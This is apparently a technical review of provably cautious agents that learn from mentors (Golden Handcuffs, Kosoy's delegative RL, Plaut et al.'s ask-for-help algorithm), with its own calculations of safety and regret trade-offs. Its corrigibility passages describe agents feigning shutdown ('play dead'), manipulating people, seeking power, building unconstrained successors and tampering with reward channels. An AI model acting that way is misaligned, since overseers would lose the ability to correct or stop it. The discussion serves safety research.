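Whether a new event sets off the trigger depends on how easily a program could pick out the moment it happens. Stopping complexity measures this. *Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited* (Andreev, Posobin and Shen, 2017) explains it with directions to a driver. "Take exit number N" gets longer as N grows, but "Take the first exit after the first bridge" stays short even if the bridge is very far away. "Take the last exit before the bridge" is not allowed, because the driver reaches the exit without knowing that the bridge comes next.

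The stopping complexity of a moment in an agent's history is the length of the shortest program that reads the history from the beginning and stops exactly at that moment, without looking ahead. The billionth step of a hospital agent's history may be hard to single out by counting, but if the first fatal overdose happens at that step, a program can stop there by checking for fatal overdoses.

*Universal probability-free prediction* (Vovk and Pavlovic, 2016) introduced the idea under the name "time complexity". The paper defines a law of nature by the finite sequences of observations that would refute it. A program that stops at the first fatal overdose corresponds to the law that fatal overdoses never happen, and it stops when that law is refuted.

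Few moments in a history can be simple in this sense. Andreev and colleagues explain that there are fewer than 2^n programs shorter than n bits, and each can stop at most once along a given history. Fewer than 1,024 moments can therefore have a complexity below 10 bits, even if the history never ends. Their version of the measure differs slightly from Ebtekar and Cohen's, but the counting argument works for both. Because so few moments are simple, an agent can treat simple moments as dangerous without handing over control forever.

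Ebtekar and Cohen also use a related quantity, the stopping probability, which is the chance that a program made of random bits stops exactly at the given moment. A k-bit program that does so contributes 2^−k to this probability, so a moment with a short stopping program has a relatively high stopping probability. The stopping probabilities over a whole history add up to less than 1.

### From simple moments to Corollary 6

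The safety proof starts with a program that runs two other programs side by side. One generates ordinary observations and rewards. The other reads the history as it grows, and as soon as this second program halts, the reward becomes −L forever. Programs of this form make up a fixed fraction of the agent's prior.

At any moment, the agent must therefore give a lasting penalty a probability of at least a constant times the moment's stopping probability. Once this reaches 2/(L + 1), even a plan that would otherwise earn the maximum has a value of at most

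1 − (L + 1) × 2/(L + 1) = −1.

The safety trigger then holds and a mentor takes over. The same calculation applies to the moment just after an action. If the optimizing policy is in control, its best action must have a value above −1, so that action can't lead to a moment with such a high stopping probability.

In Cohen and Hutter's precedent theorem, the protection came from a single modified copy of the true environment, and misleading data could make that copy implausible. Here, every world-model has modified copies with the same relative weight. Data that favour one model over another also favour its copies, so the protection doesn't depend on w(μ) or on whether the data happen to be misleading. The proof doesn't use the true environment or how the mentors choose, so it would hold even if the true environment were missing from the agent's hypotheses, although the regret theorem would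 not (own inference).

Corollary 6 applies this to catastrophes. Let E be any event whose occurrence a program can check from the history, and let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest such program. If

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

the optimizing policy never causes E until a mentor has caused it. The constant C does not depend on E or on the history. Ebtekar and Cohen prove only that C exists, so a designer can't use the corollary to calculate a safe value of L. It does show how L has to change: each extra bit in the description of a catastrophe doubles the L that the designer needs.

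### What it costs to tolerate slips

Once a mentor has caused E, the agent's protection rests, as in Cohen and Hutter's design, on world-models in which the penalty follows a later occurrence. A program for the n-th occurrence has to contain the number n as well as the test for E, and writing down n takes about log n + 2 log log(n + 1) bits, with logarithms to base 2. Since each bit doubles the required L, the general condition is

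L ≥ n log²(n + 1) × 2^(K(E) + C).

If L meets this condition, the optimizing policy does not cause any of the first n occurrences of E, so the mentors must have caused them all. The design can therefore tolerate n − 1 slips by the mentors.

The table compares the effects of different values of n, counting the first occurrence as 1 (own calculation). The last two columns cover the terms in the regret bound that contain (L + 1)² or (L + 2)² and grow as T^(2/3). They show how much those terms increase and how much longer the agent would have to run to bring their per-step average back to the same level.

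| Slips tolerated | L | Squared terms in the regret bound | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 25 | 16,000 |
| 9 | 120 | 14,000 | 3 trillion |
| 99 | 4,400 | 20 million | 8 × 10^21 |

Protecting against a fallible mentor requires L to grow only a little faster than the number of slips, but a larger L weakens the regret bound. The bound's squared terms contribute an average of about L²/T^(1/3) per step, so the run length must grow in proportion to L^6 to keep that average constant.

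The regret bound is weak even if nobody makes a mistake. Each squared shortfall is at most 1, so their sum over T steps cannot exceed T, and a bound above T adds no information. In a run of a billion steps, the last term of the bound alone exceeds a billion once L reaches 12. Even if K(E) + C were only 20 bits, L would have to be about a million, and the bound would be uninformative for runs shorter than roughly 3 × 10^38 steps (own calculation). The agent may do much better than its bound, but for runs of any realistic length the two theorems do not establish that one agent is both safe and competent.

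Ebtekar and Cohen point out another benefit of the trigger. If a mentor causes E for the first time and L is large enough, the agent immediately yields to a mentor, who can take precautions or shut the agent down. This helps if the catastrophe leaves someone able to respond and the next mentor doesn't repeat the first one's mistake.

### Exposure from exploration

The agent randomly hands control to its mentors for spells, which gives them many chances to slip. Multiplying the probability of a spell at each step by the spell's length, and summing over all steps, gives an upper limit on the expected number of steps exploring mentors take. With γ at 0.9, that limit is about 4.8 × 10^7 for a billion steps (the simpler formula in the regret bound gives 5.2 × 10^7). The table applies the exposure formula to this limit, assuming independent slips. The figures under this heading are this report's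 own calculations.

| Length of run | Exploratory mentor steps, at most | Chance of catastrophe with a slip rate of 1 in 100 million, at most | Slip rate that keeps the chance to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 310,000 (31%) | 0.3% | 1 in 31 million |
| 10^9 | 48 million (4.8%) | 38% | 1 in 4.8 billion |
| 10^12 | 6.5 billion (0.65%) | nearly 100% | 1 in 650 billion |

By the billionth step, exploratory spells start only once every thousand steps, but there may already be a 38% chance that a mentor who slips once in 100 million decisions has caused a catastrophe. A larger discount factor γ raises this risk because the length of the spells is proportional to 1/(1 − γ), which makes them ten times as long at γ = 0.99 as at γ = 0.9.

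A designer could make the agent explore less, but it would then learn more slowly what its mentors can do. With a probability of t^(−0.4) instead of t^(−1/3), and spells of the same length, the limit for a billion steps falls from 48 million to 13 million, but the fourth term of the regret bound, which covers errors in predicting the mentors, becomes about 16 times larger. With a probability of t^(−1/2), that term grows as fast as T, so the agent is no longer guaranteed to catch up with its mentors.

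The noisy mentor from the first section, who takes a catastrophic action once in 10,000 steps, would slip about 4,800 times in 48 million steps. If the agent survived, L would have to be about 720,000 times its original size to keep the optimizing policy from causing the next occurrence of E. Any fixed L would eventually be too small. To keep up with the expected number of slips, L would have to grow at least as fast as T^(2/3), and the squared terms in the regret bound would then grow faster than T.

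Safety queries add to the exposure. Theorem 3 puts an upper limit on their number, and Corollary 6 implies a lower limit. The arrival of a step again counts as an event, and its n-th occurrence is step n, so the optimizing policy can't act until n log²(n + 1) is large enough compared with L. Suppose L is just large enough to protect against the first occurrence of a catastrophe that takes 20 more bits to describe than the arrival of a step. The mentors then control at least the first 6,500 or so steps. With a slip rate of 1 in 10,000, their chance of causing a catastrophe in those steps is about 48%. If the catastrophe takes 30 more bits to describe instead of 20, the mentors control about the first 2.4 million steps. A larger L therefore restrains the optimizing policy but gives the mentors more chances to slip, as a higher β does in Cohen and Hutter's agent.

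### One good mentor, one bad mentor

Having several mentors can make the agent perform better, since the benchmark at each step is whichever mentor would do best from there. If a hospital agent can call on a surgeon and a pharmacist, it has to approach the surgeon's performance in an operation and the pharmacist's when it sets a dose. But learning takes longer with more mentors. With m equally likely mentors, ε is 1/m, so the fourth term of the regret bound grows with m². That term is 100 times larger with ten mentors than with one (own calculation).

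The agent's safety depends on all of its mentors. Exploration and the safety trigger can each put any mentor in control, and Corollary 6 restrains the optimizing policy only until any one mentor has caused E.

Kosoy's example with the extra action c shows both effects. Suppose action a gives a reward of 1, b is the trap, and the only mentor always plays the safe action c for a reward of ½. The first use of a and the first use of b are both simple events. With a large enough L, the agent never tries either and earns ½ forever, as Cohen and Hutter's agent does. A second mentor who plays a raises the benchmark to 1, and the agent learns to match it. If a third mentor wrongly believes b is the safe action, the agent falls into the trap the first time it explores with that mentor (own calculation).

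One slightly less careful mentor can make a catastrophe almost certain. If nine of ten equally likely mentors never slip and the tenth slips once in a million steps, the average slip rate is 1 in 10 million. Over 48 million exploratory steps, the chance of a catastrophe is about 99%, whereas without the tenth mentor it would be zero (own calculation). The agent does not require mentors to agree before one of them acts; a later section covers voting.

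Ebtekar and Cohen also derive a version of "don't do anything I wouldn't do" for mentors whose policies have short programs, which human mentors are unlikely to have. With a large enough L, the agent never takes an action that every mentor gives zero probability. If even one mentor is noisy enough to give every action some probability, this rule forbids nothing, however careful the other mentors are.

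### Limits that the designers concede

Nobody can run the agent as Ebtekar and Cohen define it, because its prior, its predicted values and its safety trigger are all incomputable. They note that adjusting the prior as Cohen and Hutter do would still leave a very slow algorithm. They see some hope in recent evidence that neural networks succeed because they approximate this kind of ideal prediction. If so, designers might be able to build a practical version with existing machine learning methods. Ebtekar and Hutter now both work at AIXI Labs, a small London non-profit that aims to adapt ideas of this kind to agents based on language models. The case for the agent is so far purely theoretical, and Ebtekar and Cohen say that only experiments can show whether designers can tune the trade-off between safety and performance well enough for real tasks.

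The agent also can't tell good novelty from bad. If E is the first cure of a disease that no mentor can cure, Corollary 6 keeps the optimizing policy from causing E, just as it would if E were a catastrophe. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that this could prevent the agent from achieving superhuman results. They suggest using more powerful or adventurous mentors, provided that formal verification (mathematical proof that a program behaves as specified) can show that those mentors are safe. Such a proof might be possible for a mentor that is a program, but probably not for a human.

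The agent's safety guarantee also still requires that no mentor ever causes E, even in situations that mentors inherit from other policies. A later section discusses this.

The optimizing policy plans as though no mentor will ever take over. There is a similar proposal in research on corrigibility, which is about agents that let people correct or shut them down. In that proposal, the agent plans as though nobody will ever press its shutdown button, so it has no reason to protect itself from the button. Ebtekar and Cohen warn that such an agent might learn that its operators will scrap it if the button doesn't work, and so "play dead" when they press it. Being shut down would still reduce its reward, which could lead it to manipulate people or seek power. They expect their own agent to be more robust because its trigger is internal and a mentor can take over when an unexpected failure arises.

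That advantage disappears if the agent builds a successor without the handcuffs. A mentor who took control of the original agent might then be unable to stop the new one. Corollary 6 would forbid the optimizing policy from building the first such successor if a short program could recognize from the history that the agent had just built one (own inference). But an agent could build a successor in many ways, some of which might look like ordinary programming, and Ebtekar and Cohen leave the problem open.

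## Delegative reinforcement learning

Cohen and Hutter's agent and the Golden Handcuffs agent are both safe because their priors make anything new look dangerous. Kosoy's 2019 agent instead treats an action as safe if the mentor might take it. This gives a regret bound against the best possible policy, which an agent that fell into a trap early on could not meet. But the mentor has to satisfy a stricter condition than in the other two designs, and the agent can learn to repeat a mistake that the mentor makes only once.

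### Environments paired with mentors

Kosoy's environment is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the chosen action. Each state has a known reward between 0 and 1. The agent doesn't know how actions change the state or how the mentor behaves. It starts with N equally likely hypotheses. Each hypothesis pairs a possible environment with a policy the mentor might follow there, and the true pair must be among them.

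The discount factor γ sets the agent's horizon, which is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. Kosoy scales the total discounted reward to lie between 0 and 1, so a regret of 0.1 means losing a tenth of the maximum reward possible in any environment.

The theorem requires the mentor to be "ε-sane", where ε is a number between 0 and 1. In every state, an ε-sane mentor meets two conditions:

- **No traps.** The mentor never takes an action that lowers the reward obtainable in the long run.
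- **Some skill.** The mentor takes a long-run optimal action with probability greater than ε.

Kosoy measures an action's long-run value by taking the best value obtainable after it and letting γ approach 1, so that only permanent losses count. An action meets the no-trap condition if no other action in that state has a higher long-run value. The skill condition is stricter. It requires an action that is best for every γ sufficiently close to 1, which also rules out unnecessary temporary losses.

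The skill condition is easy to meet. Kosoy's example is a multi-armed bandit, a repeated choice between actions that affect only the immediate reward. No action is a trap, so a mentor who picks at random is ε-sane as long as ε is less than one divided by the number of actions. An agent that always queried this mentor would earn only what random choice earns, so the regret bound is not trivial even though the agent may let the mentor make every decision.

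The no-trap condition is much stricter than it sounds. If one action carries no risk of a permanent loss, the mentor must never take one with even a one-in-a-billion risk. If every action carries some risk, the mentor must always take the one with the least. Suppose a surgeon must choose once between two operations that differ only in their risk of death, 1.0% for one and 1.1% for the other. A surgeon who ever chooses the riskier one is not ε-sane (own inference). The condition also applies in every state, including those the mentor would never have reached without the agent.

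### When the agent asks

The agent divides time into intervals of T steps. At the start of each interval it draws one hypothesis at random, according to their current probabilities, and adopts a plan that would be optimal if that hypothesis were true. This is posterior sampling, a known method. Kosoy adds a check before every action. If any hypothesis the agent still considers possible describes a mentor who would never take the planned action in this state, the agent queries the mentor. Otherwise it takes the action.

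Every hypothesis on the list describes an ε-sane mentor, so if a hypothesis is true, no action its mentor might take is a trap. An action that the mentor might take under every remaining hypothesis is therefore safe whichever of them is true.

After each step, the agent updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule, using the new state and, after a query, the mentor's action. It then permanently deletes every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η. If this deletes the hypothesis the agent was following, then for the rest of the interval the agent takes actions that are safe under every remaining hypothesis, and queries the mentor when no such action exists.

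Deleting improbable hypotheses lets the agent take what Kosoy calls "calculated risks". Otherwise, one very improbable hypothesis could keep forcing it to ask the mentor. However, the agent may delete the true hypothesis, with probability at most η(N − 1). It may therefore enter a trap even with a perfect mentor, although the designer can make this less likely by lowering η.

The agent makes a limited number of queries because each one is informative. It asks about a planned action only when hypotheses with a combined probability of at least η imply that the mentor would never take the action, and others with a combined probability of at least η imply that the mentor takes it with probability above ε. Watching the mentor helps the agent tell which group is right. Kosoy shows that a query yields, on average, at least a constant times ηε units of information. The agent has only ln N units to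 learn, so unless it deletes the true hypothesis, the expected number of queries is at most of the order of ln N/(ηε).

### Regret against the best policy

Averaged over the N hypotheses, the regret is at most a constant times

ηN + t/T + √((1 − γ)T ln N / η) + (1 − γ)T ln N (1/ε + A) / η².

Here A is the number of actions, and t measures how much reward the agent can lose from a recoverable mistake, roughly in units of one step's maximum reward. The first term accounts for the chance of deleting the true hypothesis. The second, third and fourth terms account, in order, for the reward lost by changing plans at the end of each interval, following plans made for the wrong environment, and interrupting a good plan with queries.

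A large T makes changes of plan rarer but keeps the agent longer with a wrong one. A low η protects the true hypothesis but requires more queries. Kosoy balances these effects by letting η shrink as (1 − γ)^(1/4) and T grow as (1 − γ)^(−1/4), so all four terms shrink at the same rate. The designer therefore has to choose the horizon in advance. Once γ is close enough to 1, the regret under any hypothesis on the list is less than

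C × (N^6 ln N (1/ε + A)(t + 1))^(1/4) × (1 − γ)^(1/4),

where C is a constant that Kosoy does not calculate. The number of queries is typically at most of the order of

(N^6 (ln N)^3 (1/ε + A)^3)^(1/4) × (1 − γ)^(−1/4).

There is also a small chance, which shrinks like the regret, that the agent makes many more queries than this.

In Kosoy's design, making the horizon 10,000 times longer cuts the regret bound to a tenth and raises the query bound tenfold. For the Golden Handcuffs agent, the same increase, from 10^8 to 10^12 steps, raises the limit on exploratory mentor steps about 700-fold (own calculation). The agent's exposure to its mentor's mistakes can therefore grow far less with task length in Kosoy's design.

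The regret bound compares the agent with the best policy from the beginning, so it also limits the risk of traps. In the basic two-action example, the best policy has a value of 1, and an agent that enters the trap within the first 0.69 horizons loses at least half of that. An agent with regret of at most 0.01 therefore has at most a 2% chance of entering the trap that early (own calculation). Neither of the previous agents' performance results supports this conclusion, because they start the comparison from wherever the agent has ended up.

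However, the bound requires very long horizons. The table shows how long the horizon must be before the regret bound falls to 0.1, assuming ten actions, ε = 0.1, t = 1 and a value of 1 for the unknown constant C (own calculation).

| Hypotheses | Horizon in steps | Order of the query bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 million | 1,300 |
| 10 | 920 billion | 550,000 |
| 100 | 1.8 × 10^18 | 1.1 billion |

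The agent may need far fewer queries than its bound allows. But twenty unknown facts with two possibilities each make about a million hypotheses, for which N^6 is about 10^36. Later critics have also objected that finite lists of hypotheses are unrealistic. Kosoy expects that other bounds are possible, for example in terms of the number of states and actions.

### A mentor with little skill

In the three-action version of the basic example, a mentor who always plays the safe action c, for a reward of ½, fails the skill condition. This mentor never takes the optimal action, so the regret bound does not apply. The agent also couldn't choose its plans as Kosoy prescribes, since the mentor must take each planned action with probability above ε. If the agent planned to play a or b anyway, it would query the mentor at every step. The mentor would keep playing c, as both hypotheses predict, so the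 agent would learn nothing and never stop querying (own inference). With the same mentor, Cohen and Hutter's agent eventually plays c by itself.

Now suppose the mentor plays the best action 1% of the time and c otherwise. The agent queries until the mentor's rare action reveals which of a and b is safe. This takes 100 queries on average, during which the agent gives up about 50 units of reward. From then on the agent earns 1 at every step, while the mentor averages 0.505 (own calculation). A mentor can therefore choose a mediocre action nearly all the time and still lead the agent to the best policy.

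Poor skill doesn't weaken the bounds much, either. With ten actions, lowering ε from 10% to 0.1% makes the regret bound about 2.7 times larger and the query bound about 19 times larger (own calculation). The theorem has no corresponding parameter for carelessness and requires a slip rate of exactly zero.

### A noisy mentor

A noisy mentor violates the no-trap condition wherever a trap exists. A designer who knows about the noise can include it in the hypotheses or leave it out, but either choice causes problems.

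If every hypothesis includes the noise, the mentor might take any action. The agent's check therefore never fails, so the agent never queries. In the basic example, it draws one of the two hypotheses at random, follows it, and has a 50% chance of entering the trap on its first move (own inference). The check depends on every action the mentor might take being safe, which is false when the mentor is noisy.

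If the hypotheses leave out the noise in the mentor's actions, none of them describes the true mentor. A single stray action by the mentor may then be impossible under the hypothesis that describes the environment correctly. If the mentor takes that action, Bayes' rule reduces the hypothesis's probability to zero, and no later evidence can raise it again.

### One lucky slip

The following example shows how an occasional slip can mislead the agent. All of its figures are this report's own calculations.

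In the starting state, the agent earns 1 at every step. Action a is safe, but action b leads to a permanent trap one time in ten and otherwise changes nothing. The agent has two hypotheses. Under the true one, b is dangerous and the mentor always plays a. Under the false one, a is dangerous and the mentor always plays b. The real mentor plays a 99% of the time and b 1%.

Whichever hypothesis the agent draws first, the mentor would never take the planned action under the other one, so the agent queries the mentor. With probability 99%, the mentor plays a, which rules out the false hypothesis, and the agent then plays a forever.

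The mentor plays b with probability 1%. One time in ten, this leads straight into the trap. The other nine times, nothing happens, but the mentor's action was impossible under the true hypothesis. The agent therefore discards the true hypothesis, concludes that b is the safe action and plays b at every step without asking again. It enters the trap after ten more steps on average, and eventually with certainty. Only entering the trap could contradict the false hypothesis, so the agent can't discover its error in time.

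The total risk is 1%, of which 0.1 percentage points come directly from the mentor's slip and 0.9 from the agent's repetition of it. The exposure formula in the first section would give only 0.1% for one query with a slip rate of 1 in 1,000, because it leaves out the risk that the agent copies a mistake that was harmless when the mentor made it.

Yet the mentor would do much worse alone. With a 1% chance of playing b and a 10% chance that b is fatal, the mentor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster at each step. Over 10,000 steps, the chance of disaster is about 99.995%, compared with 1% for the agent. The agent is never at greater risk than the mentor working alone, however long the run, because it is exposed to the mentor's error only once.

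That advantage shrinks when the agent has more to learn. If it must settle 100 separate choices of this kind with one query each, it has about a 63% chance of learning at least one wrongly. It will then repeat any mistake each time the situation returns.

If both hypotheses included the mentor's 1% error rate, the agent would do worse in the original example. It would never query, as with the noisy mentor. With intervals of ten steps, it would have a 50% chance of starting with ten plays of b, and so a 33% chance of being trapped within the first interval.

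A different check would reduce the risk. Suppose the hypotheses include the error rate, η is 0.1%, and the agent queries the mentor whenever any remaining hypothesis gives the planned action a probability below 2%. The agent then usually needs two consistent answers before it deletes a hypothesis, and the total risk falls to about 0.2%, nearly all of it from the mentor's own mistakes. But Kosoy's proof doesn't cover this rule, and the designer would have to know that, in every state, the mentor takes fatal actions less often than good ones.

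### Corrupted mentors

The 2019 paper leaves out two results that Kosoy, a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had published on a forum for alignment research. MIRI's announcement *New paper* (2019) describes both. One concerns "corruption", which means tampering with the reward signal or the mentor's advice. The other concerns catastrophes that the mentor can't prevent.

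The treatment of corruption comes from Kosoy's October 2017 post, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*. In that post, the mentor must avoid traps and give some positive probability to a nearly optimal action. Kosoy deliberately relaxed the requirements of an earlier setting, delegative inverse reinforcement learning (DIRL), in which only the mentor could see the reward and the mentor had to choose the optimal action more often than any other.

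DIRL allowed its mentor a positive slip rate, provided the rate fell fast enough as the horizon grew. For a trap in which everything is lost, the permitted rate was below e^(−h^(2/3)) for a sufficiently long horizon h. At h = 10,000, this bound is about 10^(−202) (own calculation), so the allowance is a mathematical convenience that no human mentor could use.

The 2017 post divides states into corrupt and uncorrupt. In a corrupt state, neither the rewards nor the mentor's actions are reliable. The agent must start in an uncorrupt state, and all hypotheses must agree about the rewards in uncorrupt states. While the state is uncorrupt, the mentor must never take an action that could lead to corruption or a trap. The mentor must also take a nearly optimal action with probability above ε, and at least one nearly optimal action must be certain to keep the state uncorrupt.

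Under these assumptions, Kosoy proves a regret bound that shrinks as (1 − γ)^(1/4), as in the 2019 paper. The proof replaces all the corrupt states with a single inescapable state whose reward is 0, so corruption becomes another trap, which the agent avoids in the same way as the others.

MIRI summarizes the result as a guarantee that nobody will ever tamper with the agent's reward or advice channel, and adds that the agent's own mentor can't lead it into a corrupt state. The regret bound is weaker than "never", because the agent may still delete the true hypothesis. One of the assumptions is that the mentor can't cause corruption, and a mentor whom a program could persuade to hand over control of the reward signal would not satisfy it. MIRI also remarks that protection from traps extends to harmful self-modification, which likewise depends on the assumption that the mentor would never make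 the modification.

The post calls the requirement "still unrealistic for humans in the real world". Kosoy expected the results to extend to a much larger class of environments, but not to all, and in November 2017 published a separate note on why the method fails for arbitrary environments. *Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL* replaces the original definition of a corruptible mentor with a more general one. The original required the mentor to act as though, once corruption occurred, the agent would behave as badly as possible.

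### Catastrophes that the mentor cannot prevent

A mentor cannot avoid every loss of long-run value if a disaster is already approaching, because each delay carries some chance of permanent loss. The mentor would have to prevent the disaster by the best available route, and if the mentor could do that, the agent would be unnecessary. Kosoy's *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL*, also from November 2017, addresses this problem by relaxing the no-trap condition.

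It divides the uncorrupt states into dangerous ones, where a catastrophe is impending, and safe ones, where somebody has averted it. In a dangerous state, the environment may do anything with probability δ per step, and so may the mentor. Otherwise the mentor must behave sanely, and must take the action that leads towards safety with probability above ε. In a safe state, the mentor must again never lose long-run value.

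Let τ be the expected number of steps in which the best policy would reach safety if no catastrophe intervened. When δ is much larger than 1 − γ and τ is much shorter than the horizon, the regret is at most of the order of

δ × τ^(1/4) × (1 − γ)^(−3/4).

The agent plans as though neither the environment nor the mentor ever misbehaves. The proof then adds the expected loss from either of them misbehaving before the agent reaches safety. The theorem therefore covers the kind of misleading slip described above by limiting how likely it is.

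Kosoy illustrates the result with a password of n binary digits. At each step one can add a digit or erase the last one, and either action causes the catastrophe with probability δ. Confirming the correct password leads to safety, and confirming a wrong one is fatal. The mentor types and erases at random but can recognize the correct password, and confirms it with probability ε but a wrong one only with probability δ.

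With δ of the order of n^(−5), a mentor alone wanders among exponentially many strings and almost certainly meets the catastrophe before finding the password. The agent's chance of catastrophe is at most of the order of n^(−1/4). The agent succeeds by typing a candidate password and asking the mentor about it. Kosoy compares the string to a plan that the mentor may approve or reject, so a person who could not have devised the plan can still supply the missing knowledge.

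The example is favourable to the agent because its list contains a fixed number of candidate passwords, however long they are, so it already knows nearly everything it needs. The bound on the agent's risk falls slowly, in proportion to n^(−1/4). If the hidden constant is 1, the password must have 10,000 digits before the bound falls to 10% (own calculation).

The permitted slip rate is also low. With a horizon of 10^12 steps and τ at 16, keeping the regret bound to 0.1 requires δ to be about 1 in 20 billion, again taking the hidden constant as 1. At that rate, a mentor acting alone over the whole horizon would slip about 50 times on average, so the agent tolerates a mentor who would fail without it (own calculation).

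This tolerance lasts only until the agent reaches a safe state. Kosoy considers the requirement for that state reasonably realistic, since the agent need only be able to bring about some situation that the mentor would endorse and in which no further catastrophe is pending. The two-action example has no such situation because action b stays available and the mentor may choose it at any later query. A person who errs once in 10,000 decisions, whatever the state, still fails the condition.

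## Avoiding catastrophe by asking for help in online learning

Kosoy's theorem does not cover a mentor who runs a small risk of catastrophe in every decision. In a paper first posted in 2024, Plaut and colleagues designed an agent that can learn from such a mentor. Without a prior or a list of world-models, the agent learns the mentor's policy from the answers to its queries and tries to be about as safe as the mentor would have been on the same inputs. In exchange, the mentor must always give the same answer to the same input, and reusing that answer for a similar input must be nearly as safe as asking again. A dangerous mentor can meet these conditions even when a somewhat better one does not.

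### Payoffs that the agent never sees

In online learning, inputs arrive one per round, and the agent must respond to each before seeing the next. Suppose each input is a spot on a patient's X-ray, which the agent can operate on or ignore. The payoff of an action is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximize the product of its payoffs over T rounds, which is its probability of avoiding catastrophe in all of them.

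The agent never observes a payoff, just as a hospital that ignores a spot eventually finds out whether the patient survived, but not whether the risk was 1% or 3%. The agent therefore learns only from queries, in which the mentor takes the action that the mentor's policy assigns to the current input. Payoffs may change from round to round, and an adversary may choose each input after seeing everything the agent has done.

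Sublinear regret, the usual goal, is too lenient when one loss can be final. If an agent adds a risk of 1/√T in each round, its average added risk goes to zero as T grows, but its chance of getting through a million rounds is about e^(−1000) (own calculation). Plaut and colleagues therefore require "subconstant" regret, meaning that the total itself must go to zero as T grows. Their main measure is multiplicative regret:

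log ∏ μ_t(x_t, π^m(x_t)) − log ∏ μ_t(x_t, y_t)

Here μ_t(x, y) is the payoff of action y for input x in round t, π^m is the mentor's policy, y_t is the agent's action, and the products run over all T rounds. If the mentor would have a 90% probability of avoiding catastrophe and the multiplicative regret is 0.01, the agent's probability is about 89.1% (own calculation). Additive regret is the sum of the mentor's payoffs minus the sum of the agent's.

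### Local generalization

An agent that rarely asks has to reuse old answers. Plaut and colleagues justify this with an assumption they call local generalization. There must be a number L such that, for any two inputs x and x′ and in every round,

|μ_t(x, π^m(x)) − μ_t(x, π^m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

For input x, the left side compares the action the mentor would take for x with the one the mentor would take for x′. The right side is L times the distance between x and x′, which are points in an n-dimensional space.

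Suppose operating carries a 1% risk regardless of the spot's size, and ignoring a spot carries a risk of a third of a percentage point per millimetre. The safest policy is then to operate on spots larger than 3 mm. An agent that ignores a 3.1 mm spot because the mentor ignored a 3 mm one adds about 0.03 percentage points of risk. A mentor who follows the safest policy satisfies the inequality with L of about 0.0033 per millimetre (own calculation).

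The assumption can fail even for a perfect mentor. If ignoring a spot became fatal at exactly 3 mm, spots of 2.999 mm and 3.001 mm would need different answers, and no L would be large enough for all such pairs. Plaut and colleagues respond that these two spots are not really similar, and that a better encoding of the X-ray would place them far apart. The agent needs some way to measure how far a new input is from earlier ones under a suitable encoding, but it doesn't need to know the encoding itself or the value of L. Machine learning has methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs, but Plaut and colleagues leave open whether those methods measure the right kind of distance.

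The paper also proves that the agent needs an assumption of this kind. Suppose the mentor takes action 1 for inputs in one short secret interval and action 0 everywhere else, and any departure from this policy is fatal. If the agent can make 1,000 queries in a million rounds, the proof divides the range of inputs into about 31,600 sections and places the interval in one of them. The agent has at most about a 3% chance of finding it, yet about 32 inputs will fall inside it (own calculation). The mentor's policy is simple, but the agent can't infer where the interval is from the mentor's actions on similar inputs outside it.

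### Why a few queries are not enough

Local generalization isn't sufficient either. Theorem 4.1 gives a lower bound on the regret of any algorithm whose queries grow more slowly than T. To prove it, Plaut and colleagues draw inputs uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1, which they divide into f equal sections. In each section, a coin flip decides which of two actions is right. The right action always has a payoff of 1. The wrong action's payoff is 1 at the edges of the section and falls linearly to 1 − L/(2f) in the middle. Because both actions are perfectly safe at the edges, the right action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization.

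A query in one section gives the agent no information about the others, so in a section without queries it can only guess, and is wrong about half the time. The proof then depends on the choice of f, the number of sections. A larger f leaves more sections without a query but makes each mistake less dangerous. If the agent makes Q queries, setting f to about √(QT) gives far more sections than queries, while the mistakes are still dangerous enough that their combined risk is large.

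With L = 1, a million rounds and 1,000 queries, there are about 31,600 sections, and the wrong action has an average risk of 8 in a million each time it is chosen. The agent chooses it about 484,000 times, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 2%, compared with 100% for the mentor (own calculation).

In general, the worst-case regret is at least on the order of L√(T/(Q + 1)), where Q is the largest average number of queries the algorithm makes in any environment. If Q grows more slowly than T, this bound grows without limit, and by Corollary 4.1.1 the agent's worst-case chance of avoiding catastrophe goes to zero even if the mentor is perfect. An agent that knows nothing about the form of the mentor's policy must therefore keep asking for help at a steady rate, which exposes it to the mentor's mistakes for as long as it runs.

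### Policies that an agent can learn

In this construction, the mentor's policy can change its answer as many times as there are sections. To rule this out, Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and that this class is simple enough to learn. They measure simplicity in two standard ways.

The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the largest number of inputs for which a policy class allows every possible combination of answers. For example, the class of policies that operate on every spot above some size has VC dimension 1. Either answer is possible for a single spot, but no policy in the class operates on the smaller of two spots and ignores the larger. In the construction behind Theorem 4.1, the VC dimension equals the number of sections.

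The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on every deterministic learner by choosing inputs one at a time. It is infinite for the class of size thresholds. The adversary presents a spot whose size is in the middle of the undecided range, declares the learner's answer wrong, and repeats this indefinitely in the half that remains.

The adversary in Plaut and colleagues' theorem may choose the inputs freely if the Littlestone dimension is finite. If only the VC dimension is finite, the inputs must be "σ-smooth", which means that the adversary chooses a distribution for each input, with density at most 1/σ times the uniform density. With σ at 0.01, the adversary can concentrate an input on 1% of the range but can't pick its exact value, so it can't keep halving the undecided range forever.

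The mentor's policy must be in the class, so this is again a realizability assumption, but it concerns only the mentor, and the class may be infinite. Kosoy's agent, by comparison, needs a finite list of hypotheses about the mentor and the environment together.

### The algorithm

The designer supplies the number of rounds T, the class of policies with its dimension d, and a small number ε. The agent replaces the class with a finite list of policies that approximates every member, and gives each policy on the list a weight of 1. In each round it then does the following:

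1. With probability p = 1/√(εT), it makes a routine query. Each policy on the list that would have answered differently loses a small share of its weight.
2. If it makes no routine query, it draws a policy at random, in proportion to the weights, and looks up the action that this policy proposes.
3. It finds the most similar stored input for which the mentor took the proposed action. If that input is farther away than ε^(1/n), or if there is none, the agent queries the mentor and stores the answer. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

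After a routine query, the agent still runs the distance check on an action that fits the mentor's answer, to decide whether to store that answer.

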